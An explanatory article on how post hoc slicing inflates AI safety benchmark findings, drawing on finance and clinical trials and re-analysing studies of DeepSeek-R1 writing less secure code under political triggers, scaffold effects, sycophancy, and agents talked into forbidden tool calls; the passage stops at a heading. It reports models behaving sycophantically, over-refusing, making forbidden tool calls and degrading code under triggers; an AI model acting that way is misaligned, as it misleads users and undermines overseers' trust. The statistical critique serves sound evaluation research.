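# Post hoc subgroup findings in AI safety benchmarks: what finance's corrections for repeated backtests can and cannot do

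## What is post hoc subgroup discovery, and how large an effect can it produce from nothing?

Post hoc subgroup discovery means dividing a study's results into parts after seeing them, then reporting a part in which the effect stands out. In AI safety, the results usually come from a benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts that an evaluator sends to a language model. Many of these prompts request harmful help. A scorer, often a second language model, labels each response safe or unsafe, and the share labeled unsafe is the model's unsafe rate. An evaluator can compute that rate for the whole benchmark or for any part of it, called a slice, such as the prompts about fraud, in one language, or with a certain wording.

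A slice is post hoc if the evaluator chose it after looking at the results. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, a guide for reviewers of medical evidence, defines an a priori slice as one that researchers plan and document before they examine the data, ideally with a predicted direction of effect. According to the guide, no test of statistical significance is reliable for a post hoc slice. Corrections for the number of comparisons are an attempt to make such tests more reliable, but they depend on someone having counted the comparisons.

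Investment researchers met the same problem with trading rules. A simple rule is to hold a share whenever its average price over the last few days exceeds its average over some longer period. A backtest simulates how such a rule would have performed on past prices. Analysts often grade a backtest by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above a benchmark (usually a risk-free asset such as a government note) divided by the standard deviation of returns. An analyst can try any number of short and long periods on one price history and publish the best pair. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated that if ten rules with a true Sharpe ratio of zero are tested on one year of prices, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 on average. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for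 this.

### Trials, families and errors

A trial is one comparison that an analyst looked at and could have reported. It can be a slice, a scoring rule or a backtest, and it counts whether or not the analyst published it.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%. When there is no true difference, a test that follows this rule gives a false alarm one time in 20, which is tolerable for one test but much less so for 40. Statisticians therefore group the tests they correct together into a family and measure errors across the whole family. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If an evaluator reports that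 ten slices improved and two of them did not, the false share in that study is 20%, and the false discovery rate is the average of such shares over many repetitions.

What counts as a false finding depends on the claim. A claimed gain, such as "the new version is safer on X", is about a rate over all prompts of some kind, so no single response can establish it. A claimed vulnerability, such as "the model fails on Y", may mean that the model gave a dangerous answer to a particular prompt. One checked response establishes that, however many other prompts the tester tried first. But the claim may instead mean that the model fails more often on Y than elsewhere. That is also a claim about a rate, and selection can distort it as easily as it distorts a claimed gain.

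### Why safety benchmarks have so many slices

*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) presents DiagSafe, a benchmark that sorts prompts into 11 broad harm categories, 34 narrower ones and 84 labels at the finest level. The study covers 11 models, so the middle level alone gives 374 unsafe rates, and comparing every pair of models within each of the 34 categories gives 1,870 comparisons. The paper reports that models with similar overall rates fail in markedly different categories, and that the models diverge much more at the second level than at the first. Real differences may well explain most of this, but some extra divergence would appear even among identical models, because narrower categories hold fewer prompts and their rates vary more by chance.

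Testing in several languages multiplies the count again. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise that crossed five harm categories with ten languages and two models, making 100 cells. For each cell, the testers could look at the rates of acceptable answers, refusals, and disagreement between the judge model and human annotators.

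The cells can also be very small. In one phase, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew five prompts from each of 18 risk categories, so each prompt accounts for a fifth of its category's score. It sampled several responses to each prompt, which shows how reliably a model handles that prompt but does not make the five prompts more representative of their category.

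The choice of scorer can also change a benchmark's results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five safety benchmarks into prompts and scorers, then tested 13 open-source models on every combination. They generated each response once and reused it for all five scorers, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring alone. The unsafe rate for responses to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts was 97% under that benchmark's own scorer and about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% under the other four. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across combinations of prompts and scorer, but one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine rank positions out of 13.

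*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for a single judge model and finds that wording alone moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Even surface rewording within one type of instruction moved it by up to 20.1 points. The study does not establish which version is the most accurate, so an analyst has no obvious reason to prefer one.

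Unlike sampling noise, these scoring effects are mostly systematic. The scorers apply different standards, so a rerun would show much the same gaps. But an evaluator who chooses a scorer after seeing the results has more outcomes to pick from, and each combination of slice and scorer is another trial.

### Searching without meaning to

Some selection is deliberate, or close to it. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists "subset hacking" among the ways researchers obtain flattering results. In subset hacking, the researcher reports the part of a benchmark on which the model happens to do well.

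Most post hoc subgroup findings probably arise without deliberate fishing. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem after running only a single test. They write the test as T, the data as y and the choices in the analysis (which cases to exclude, which measure to use, which subgroup to examine) as φ. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes φ in advance and computes T(y; φ). A researcher who fishes computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different.

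Suppose a developer retrains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The evaluator sees no change overall, notices that responses to English prompts have improved, and runs a significance test on those prompts alone. The result is significant, and it seems plausible because most of the training examples were in English. But if the improvement had appeared in long conversations instead, or only under the stricter of two scorers, the evaluator would have tested that and had a plausible explanation for it too. The evaluator computed only one p-value, but the procedure had at least three chances to produce a significant result.

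Gelman and Loken concede that judging an analysis by tests nobody ran is somewhat paradoxical, but they point out that it follows from the definition of a p-value. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give a result like the one observed over imaginary repetitions of the study, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. They consider it reasonable to refine a hypothesis in light of the data, and they do so themselves. They also say that multiplicity would do little harm if real differences and samples were large, measurement errors small and variation low. A harm category with 50 prompts and a debatable scorer meets few of these conditions.

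This makes the size of the family of tests hard to determine, because even a log of every test an evaluator ran omits the tests they would have run if the data had been different.

### The star signs in ISIS-2

The best-known precedent comes from clinical trials. In the ISIS-2 trial, doctors at 417 hospitals randomly assigned 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo, alongside a second randomised treatment. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reports that 9.4% of the aspirin group died of vascular causes within five weeks, against 11.8% of the placebo group. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra, a difference well within chance, and cut the odds by 28% among everyone else. The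 12 signs can form 66 different pairs, so it is not very surprising that aspirin appeared harmful in one of them.

The investigators concluded that the best estimate for each sign is the result for all patients together. The star-sign analysis served as a comparison for two medically plausible subgroups, people with diabetes and people with an earlier heart attack, who also seemed to get no benefit from aspirin. Those anomalies were only about as large as the astrological one, and the investigators discounted both because other evidence did not support them. They did allow that the size of a treatment's effect may really differ between biological subgroups, though its direction probably does not. Harm categories deserve the same allowance, because they too differ from one another in ways that star signs do not.

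A small change in the analysis can move such a finding to a different subgroup, as happened in ISIS-1, an earlier trial in the series. The EBCTCG, a collaboration of researchers who run breast cancer trials, recounts that the drug atenolol reduced deaths on the first two days by 30% overall and by 71% among patients born under Leo. When the analysts counted deaths over the first eight days instead, only patients born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

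*Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach et al., 2017) examined 64 randomised trials whose abstracts made 117 subgroup claims. Only 46 of the claims had support from an interaction test, which checks whether the effect differs between subgroups. (A significant effect in one subgroup and a non-significant one in another is weaker evidence, because the two estimates may still be close.) Of those 46, researchers had specified 13 in advance and had adjusted one for multiple testing. Later trials or meta-analyses had tried to corroborate five, and none found a significant subgroup effect. Five retests are too few to show that the other 41 findings are false, and a retest can miss a real effect, but the rarity of retesting is itself a large part of the problem.

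### An example with 40 categories

Suppose the old and new versions of a model have the same true unsafe rate, 10%, on every kind of prompt. An evaluator tests both on a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, 50 in each of 40 harm categories, and looks for categories in which the new version scores as safer. Because the true rates are equal, any improvement the evaluator finds is due to chance.

The first step is to calculate the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) sets out the standard formulas. For a rate of 10% on 50 prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. For the difference between two independent rates, the variances add, so the standard error is √(0.0018 + 0.0018), or 6 points. If both versions answer the same prompts and tend to fail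 on the same ones, a paired comparison has a smaller error. Over all 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between independent rates is just under 1 point, so the overall comparison would correctly show almost no change.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, which checks only for gains, a gain is significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, here about 10 points. Each category has a 95% chance of staying below that threshold, so the chance that all 40 do is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The chance of at least one "significant" gain is therefore about 87%, and the average number is two. Because no category has really changed, any gain the evaluator reports is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are both 87%. An evaluator who would also have reported a deterioration of the same size has a 98.5% chance of finding at least one "significant" change.

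The size of the best gain follows from the expected maximum, the average size of the largest of N results when only chance is at work. For N independent results on a standard normal scale, Bailey and colleagues use the approximation

K(N) ≈ (1 − g) z(1 − 1/N) + g z(1 − 1/(Ne))

in which z is the normal quantile function (z(0.975), for instance, is 1.96, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 97.5% of the time), g is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 40 categories the two quantiles are 1.96 and 2.36, so K(40) = 0.423 × 1.96 + 0.577 × 2.36, or about 2.2. Multiplied by a standard error of 6 points, that is a gain of about 13 points.

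In a typical best category, the old version might give nine unsafe responses out of 50 and the new one two or three. The evaluator could truthfully write that unsafe responses in this category fell by at least two thirds.

K grows slowly with N because the normal distribution has thin tails. The largest of N results tends to be near the value that about one result in N exceeds. The proportion of results above a value x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N), which Bailey and colleagues give as an upper bound on K. Doubling that bound would require raising N to its fourth power, from 40 slices to about 2.6 million. With 50 prompts in every slice, the expected best gain would be 13 points for 40 slices and 18 points for 400.

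That is reassuring only if the slices stay the same size. Dividing a fixed set of 2,000 prompts into more slices leaves fewer prompts in each, which raises the standard error of each slice's result.

| Slices | Prompts per slice | Standard error of a difference (points) | K(N) | Expected best gain from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.0 | 1.57 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 4.2 | 1.90 | 8.1 |
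| 40 | 50 | 6.0 | 2.19 | 13.1 |
| 80 | 25 | 8.5 | 2.45 | 20.8 |

All of these figures use a normal approximation for the differences, which is rough at 50 prompts and rougher at 25. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst when rates are near 0% or 100%. If a version gives no unsafe responses in a category, its estimated standard error there is zero, and this happens in at least one category in about a third of runs of the 40-category example. Rates based on 50 prompts also move in steps of 2 points, so the chance of at least one false gain depends heavily on the exact threshold for significance. By an exact binomial calculation, it is 93% if a 10-point difference counts as significant and 74% if the evaluator requires 12. The exact expected best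 gain is 13.0 points, almost the same as the approximate figure.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the tendency of the largest of several noisy estimates to exceed its true value. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that, if the competing estimates differ only in their noise, the winner overestimates by the standard deviation of the noise times the expected maximum, which is the calculation above. Another of the paper's results matters when slices differ in size. Among ten bidders for the same item, one who knows its exact value wins only if all nine others underestimate it, which happens about one time in 500. Similarly, when nothing has really changed, a large category with a well-measured rate will seldom head a list of gains, and small categories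 will take the top places.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to public leaderboards of language models. In one example, it estimates that selection inflated a score by 0.9 points and adjusts the score to 78.3%. That inflation is far less than 13 points, though a score on a whole benchmark is normally based on many more questions than a score on a single harm category. The paper also notes that scores near the top are biased upward and scores near the bottom downward.

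In safety benchmarks, claimed vulnerabilities come from the worst-scoring categories. Even if we consider only one of the two versions in the example, whose true unsafe rate is 10% in every category, the worst of its 40 categories will show an unsafe rate of about 20% on average. An evaluator could report that the model is twice as likely to fail on that topic as it is overall, but the difference would be due to chance, like the 13-point gain.

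If the evaluator writes 50 new prompts for the winning category and runs the two versions again, the expected gain is zero, because the luck that put the category first does not carry over. The new version will score higher in about 43% of such repeats, lower in another 43%, and the same in the rest. It will gain 14 points or more in about 1.5% of them. Rerunning the old prompts is a much weaker check, because any luck in the choice of prompts remains.

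Selection also inflates real effects. Suppose the new version has a true unsafe rate of 6% in every category, 4 points better than the old version. The standard error of a difference is now 5.4 points, and the best category will show a gain of about 16 points, four times the true gain.

More realistically, the true gain varies from one category to another. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes this case for a procedure that repeatedly generates several candidate changes to a system and keeps the one with the best measured result. On average, the fraction of the winner's measured lead over the other candidates that is real equals the reliability of the measurements, which is the share of the variation between measured effects that reflects true differences. Keeping only results that look good is enough to cause bias, even without choosing the largest of many. For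 example, if a change makes a system worse by one standard error, the measurements that nonetheless show an improvement overstate the change's true effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

Suppose the true gains in the 40 categories average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 9 and 36, so the reliability is 9/45, or 20%. The best category will show a gain of about 15 points, of which about 3 are real. With 200 prompts in each category instead of 50, the noise falls to 3 points and the reliability rises to 50%. The best measured gain then falls to about 9 points, while the true gain behind it rises to between 4 and 5.

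## What happened when published AI safety findings were checked?

A published safety finding can fail a check because it was a chance result that someone picked out. It can also replicate consistently but have a different cause from the one first reported. Or it may depend on a choice in the analysis, such as the scorer, and change under another reasonable choice. Correcting for the number of comparisons addresses only the first problem.

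### A vulnerability picked from 121 configurations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive phrases make the model's code less secure (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The testers added phrases irrelevant to the coding tasks to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without an added phrase, and in 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

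The testers sent every combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 configurations of phrases five times, which gave 250 responses per configuration, so 27.2% is 68 responses. A judge model rated each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a human annotator on 85 responses. CrowdStrike did not say which scores counted as severe. It named Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet as references that led to significantly less secure code, but it gave no overall rate for each and mentioned no correction for the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons against the baseline at the 5% level, about six would be significant by chance alone.

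In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected cherry-picking. The company had reported a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. Uren assumed the unreported rates were less bad.

CrowdStrike published no test that adjusts for the 121 configurations, but its figures are enough for a rough one. If none of the phrases has any effect, the true rate is 19% everywhere, and the standard error of a rate based on 250 responses is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250), or 2.5 percentage points. By the approximation for the expected maximum, the highest of 121 such rates will be, on average, 2.6 standard errors above 19%, or 25.4%. Chance alone would therefore typically produce a largest rise of 6.4 points, compared with the 8.2 points CrowdStrike reported.

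The reported rate is 3.3 standard errors above the baseline. For a single configuration chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.0005. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this p-value by the number of tests, which gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one test would produce a result this high by chance. The corrected value is 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. But these figures rely on a normal approximation, which understates the probability of a result this high. An exact binomial calculation gives a probability of 0.001 for 68 or more vulnerable responses out of 250, or 0.12 after correction.

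The number of tests to correct for is debatable. CrowdStrike's list contains 13 named organizations, 12 general settings and nine geopolitical options, counting "none" as both a setting and a geopolitical option. Pairing each setting with each geopolitical option gives 108 configurations, and the organizations bring the total to 121. Seven of the geopolitical options are sensitive, so 84 configurations contain a sensitive reference. One could reasonably correct for those 84 alone, since the company expected them to do harm, but this only lowers the corrected value from 0.12 to 0.08.

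If the testers did build the set this way, the baseline is the configuration with neither a setting nor a geopolitical reference, and the 19% is itself an estimate from 250 responses, which makes the comparison noisier. But the calculation treats all 50 tasks as equally likely to produce vulnerable code, which overstates the noise if they differ. Suppose ten tasks produce it 75% of the time and the other 40 produce it 5% of the time. The average is still 19%, but the results for most tasks are fairly predictable, so the rate over the same 50 tasks varies less between runs.

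| Baseline rate | Tasks | Standard error of the rise (points) | One-sided p-value | After multiplying by 121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | All alike | 2.5 | 0.0005 | 0.06 |
| Estimated from 250 responses | All alike | 3.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Known exactly | Ten prone to flaws | 1.7 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Estimated from 250 responses | Ten prone to flaws | 2.5 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

These figures all use the normal approximation, and they range from overwhelming evidence to none. The company's published totals are not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth. Rates for each task would be enough, but the answer would still cover only these 50 tasks.

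A better test, for which CrowdStrike already has the data, would compare all the sensitive references with the neutral ones within the same settings. The seven sensitive options across 12 settings have 21,000 responses, while "based in the USA" and no reference have 6,000 between them. If all tasks were alike, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points, so a gap of 2 points would be clearly detectable. Because this would be a single test, it would not need a correction for 121 tests. It would also separate the effect of mentioning Tibet from that of mentioning industrial control systems, which the headline comparison does not do because its baseline mentions neither.

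Other results in the same report make the general claim more plausible than the headline figure does. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied, and a gap that large is not a product of selection. CrowdStrike also says that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. In a follow-up, the testers combined several of the triggers they had found in one request for a web app about Uyghurs. Every version of the app had severe security flaws, while apps for a football fan club had milder ones. Running a fresh test of phrases chosen earlier is the right approach, but the company did not say how many times it ran either request.

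The headline example had also changed. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, recorded an earlier version of the claim in September, that code for certain groups had nearly twice as many flaws. In Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, the example was a computer system for the Islamic State. By November it was Tibet, and the increase was smaller. The two versions may use different measures, since a count of flaws is not a share of vulnerable responses, but a second measure also means more trials.

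One forum user, gersonkroiz, tried two of the triggers and a control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests for language models, and saw no noticeable difference. The test used static analysis, in which a program looks for known flaws in code, instead of the judge model. If each trigger ran on all 282 samples and the baseline was again near 19%, the standard error of a difference would be 3.3 points. The test would then have had a fair chance of detecting an 8-point rise, but little chance of detecting one of 2 or 3 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the headline figure than against the general claim.

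### Differences too large for chance

An extreme result in one slice can also be real. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by dividing up tasks, calling tools or having a second copy of the model check the answer. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the merits). One scaffold, map-reduce, breaks a question into parts, has the model answer each separately, and combines the answers.

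On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce had opposite effects on two models. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Across the five models with usable sycophancy data, the average changed by only 0.4 points.

Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between these two results, even if someone picked them for it from all 69 changes in the study (23 usable pairs of model and benchmark, each with three scaffolds). Each rate is based on about 500 questions or more, so the standard error of a change is at most a little over 3 points, and the largest of 69 chance gains would average less than 8. Gringras had also planned a test of whether scaffolds affect all models alike, and it decisively rejected that idea. In this case, an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed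 real differences between models.

Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses, so we can see how many failed. Only one of the four predictions about individual benchmarks held up. As predicted, a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, raised non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 points. Gringras expected the same scaffold to increase over-refusal, but the rise from 30.9% to 32.0% was not significant. He also expected truthfulness to stay the same under every scaffold, but map-reduce cut it from 83.5% to 64.2%. Another prediction, that safety would decline steadily as scaffolds became more complex, passed its statistical test, but nearly all of the decline came from map-reduce.

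Some questions in the bias benchmark do not contain enough information to answer, so the unbiased reply is "unknown". The remaining prediction was that scaffolds would make this reply more common. The multi-agent scaffold raised its rate from 96.8% to 98.6%, with a p-value of about one in a million. ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, did not raise it, so Gringras counted the prediction as unconfirmed. Without a public record of the prediction, an author could easily have reported the multi-agent result alone as a gain in safety. That would have been misleading, because the same scaffold cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that do contain the answer.

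After preregistering the study, Gringras found that the registered sycophancy questions tested factual knowledge instead, and replaced them through an addendum. Gringras also added a sixth model and changed the statistical method. The paper lists these changes, so readers can judge them.

Correcting for multiple comparisons made little difference in *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from acting on it. The researchers gave six models mock tools, such as one that retrieves patient records, and tried to talk them into forbidden uses. Each model worked under three system prompts: a neutral one, one urging caution and one urging it to use its tools. Comparing every pair of prompts for each model gave 18 planned tests. All 18 were significant at the 5% level, and 16 remained so after a Bonferroni correction.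 The two that lost significance had the smallest differences, 5 and 6 points.

Those tests treated three repeats of each scenario as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. When Cartagena and Teixeira kept only one randomly chosen run of each scenario, 13 of the 16 were still significant, including the benefit of the cautious prompt for every model. Their planned findings are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though this does not establish what the findings mean.

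### Effects that recur for another reason

One apparent safety gain in that study came largely from a model using its tools less. Urging DeepSeek V3.2 to use its tools raised the share of interactions without a forbidden call from 21% to 50%, while the same prompt lowered that share for the other five models. The p-value is below 10⁻³², so the result would remain significant after correction for any number of comparisons an evaluator could make. But the model's average number of calls per interaction fell from 3.4 to 1.8, and interactions without a single call, which count as safe automatically, rose from 7% to 35%. Among interactions with at least one call, the safe share rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement had this effect.

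The same adjustment changes the ranking of models. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Among interactions with any tool use, all six models avoided them in 11% to 24%. These adjusted figures still need care because a model that uses tools selectively leaves a different mix of scenarios in the comparison. For someone deploying the model, avoiding a forbidden call is a benefit whatever the reason, but it would be a mistake to describe it as better judgment.

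The map-reduce scaffold lowered safety by 7.3 points on average across Gringras's benchmarks. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up, so the drop may not mean that models become less careful when they delegate. In a trace of 150 cases, half of the original inputs contained options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to the separate workers did. When Gringras added the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The added text also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

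The drop still affects anyone who runs such a scaffold, but it is weaker evidence about the models' dispositions than the average suggests. A developer who wanted to fix it would change the scaffold before retraining the model.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a 2025 sycophancy benchmark, and found a similar problem in a published result. SycEval measures how often a model gives way when a user objects to its answer. On mathematics questions, its developers reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the model's answer and 56.52% when it came afterward, and they attributed the gap to timing. The audit found that the prompts also differed in content at the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, where the early objection proposed a specific alternative answer and the late one said only that the model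 was wrong.

Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, a late objection that names an answer, and tested small open models on all three versions. They used multiple-choice questions as well as SycEval's own datasets and free-form procedure. They measured the follow rate, the share of final responses that matched the answer the user proposed.

| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer (points) | Effect of objecting early, with naming held fixed (points) |
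|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five conditions, the effect of timing reversed once both objections named an answer. The free-form results for Llama-3.1-8B are the most convincing evidence that naming was responsible. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two strengths where the original late objection had not named one. At the other two strengths, where SycEval's prompts already named an answer, the difference was about 5 points and not significant.

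Rerunning SycEval as published would have appeared to confirm its finding and would not have exposed this flaw. With the original prompts, Gupta and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as SycEval's developers did, and on Qwen2.5-3B it was much larger, at 31.4 points. However, the audit does not show how much of SycEval's own 5-point gap came from naming, because SycEval tested proprietary models and its figures combine all four strengths, including the two without the flaw. Two of the three reversals also come from the same model.

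StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), found that earlier scoring methods overstated how well many jailbreaks worked. A prompt could stop a model from refusing and still produce an answer too vague or incoherent to help an attacker. The lack of a refusal was therefore a poor measure of harm, even though it was repeatable.

### Findings that depend on the analysis

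A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. The analyst lists the defensible ways to analyze a dataset, runs all of them, and plots the estimates in order of size. Gringras's main curve varied which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three), and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or drop them (two), giving 18 specifications. The map-reduce scaffold significantly lowered safety in all 18. Its odds ratio, the odds of a safe response with the scaffold divided by the odds without it, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73.

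A wider specification curve varied nine choices and had 384 specifications, of which 256 included map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered safety in 249 of these, and the decrease was significant in 233. The multi-agent scaffold's effect was far less stable. The main analysis found a small decrease of 0.8 points, but 74.2% of specifications in the wider curve showed a significant improvement, so a researcher who reported only one specification could have concluded that the scaffold either lowered or improved safety, depending on which one they chose.

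Agreement across a specification curve is weaker evidence than it appears, since every specification uses the same responses. A curve also covers only the choices that someone thought to include. Gringras had planned for 29 kinds of choice, but the main curve varied three. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for a multiple-choice answer, which created a 48-point gap between two frameworks. Reading the raw responses revealed the error, which the specification curve had not detected, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

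Some of the study's findings changed when it was revised. An earlier forum post about it, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a 16.2-point difference between open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same bias questions. In the October 2026 version, the difference is 4.8 points. The post also reported that the multi-agent scaffold reduced over-refusal, but the later version shows a small, non-significant increase. The largest scaffold effects, the 7.3-point loss from map-reduce and the opposite effects on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, are the same in both.

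The scoring rule mattered most for the exploratory findings. An early version of the paper classified refusals by keyword, although the preregistration had specified a judge model. Gringras later compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, and keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The rate at which sensitive information leaked between steps of a scaffold was 39.3% by keywords and 4.4% by the judge. DeepSeek's behavior on borderline requests appeared to weaken by 14.2 points by keywords, but changed by 3.6 points in the other direction by the judge. Only a reduction in over-refusal under map-reduce was similar under both methods, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge.

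Judge models can disagree too. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks before giving medical advice. Four models answered 300 questions each, with and without the prompt. According to the main judge, unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points before rounding. When a judge from another company scored the same answers, the drop was 13.1 points.

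The study made 13 tests, covering the overall result, four models, three datasets and five types of question. After correction for multiple testing, 12 were still significant. The exception was cases with complete information, where a prompt about missing evidence has little to fix. This is a strong result by the standards of multiple testing, but the gain is nearly halved under another judge. The corrected tests don't show this because they only check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, which it is under both judges.

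Doctors who reviewed a sample of the disputed answers, without knowing how either judge had scored them, sided with the milder judge on all 46 that they could assess. This result rests on two reviewers, because Afrasyab excluded a third who had called 87.8% of these answers unsafe after calling 5.8% unsafe in another set, and who had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. The exclusion seems justified, but Afrasyab made it after seeing the data, and the paper is right to report it.

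In the subgroup of cases with contradictory evidence, the prompt appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash less safe, but the effect changed sign under the second judge. Afrasyab therefore declined to conclude that the prompt had backfired. On answerable cases with complete information, the prompt reduced correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The safety score could not capture this drop because it counts declining to answer as safe.

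The way an analyst groups tests can decide the verdict. Gupta and colleagues' second finding about SycEval concerned the instruction that tells a model how to format its answer. Moving this instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave way by 19.0 points and lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B by 7.8 points. The difference in effect between the two models has a p-value of 0.0059.

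Gupta and colleagues corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on. Once one p-value fails, all those after it fail too. They tried three families of tests.

| Family | Number of tests | Difference from moving the instruction (p = 0.0059) | Timing reversal on Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.0162) |
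|---|---|---|---|
| Primary hypotheses | 6 | Survives (threshold 0.0167) | Survives (threshold 0.025) |
| Instruction-position tests | 13 | Fails (threshold 0.0042) | Not in this family |
| All reported contrasts | 41 | Fails (threshold 0.0021) | Fails (threshold 0.0023) |

Gupta and colleagues adopted the family of six. They argue that the largest family counts replications and technical checks as if they were new claims, so a researcher who checks more faces a stricter test. The objection is fair, but the finding survives only in the smallest family, and a choice of family is more persuasive when researchers make it before they know the p-values. Gupta and colleagues say that the choice of family changes the verdict on one result. Their list of 41 contrasts shows that it also changes a second, the timing reversal on Qwen2.5-3B. Two reversals pass in every family that includes them, and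 both come from Llama-3.1-8B.

A follow-up with free-form answers only partly supports the finding about instructions. Moving the instruction lowered the follow rate by 5.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. Gupta and colleagues say the difference between the models has the same sign as before, but the sign depends on the order of subtraction. Subtracting Qwen3-4B's change from the other model's gives +26.8 points in the first experiment and −6.1 in the second. Both experiments indicate that position can matter and that its effect varies by model, but they do not establish a consistent direction.

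### How few direct replications there are

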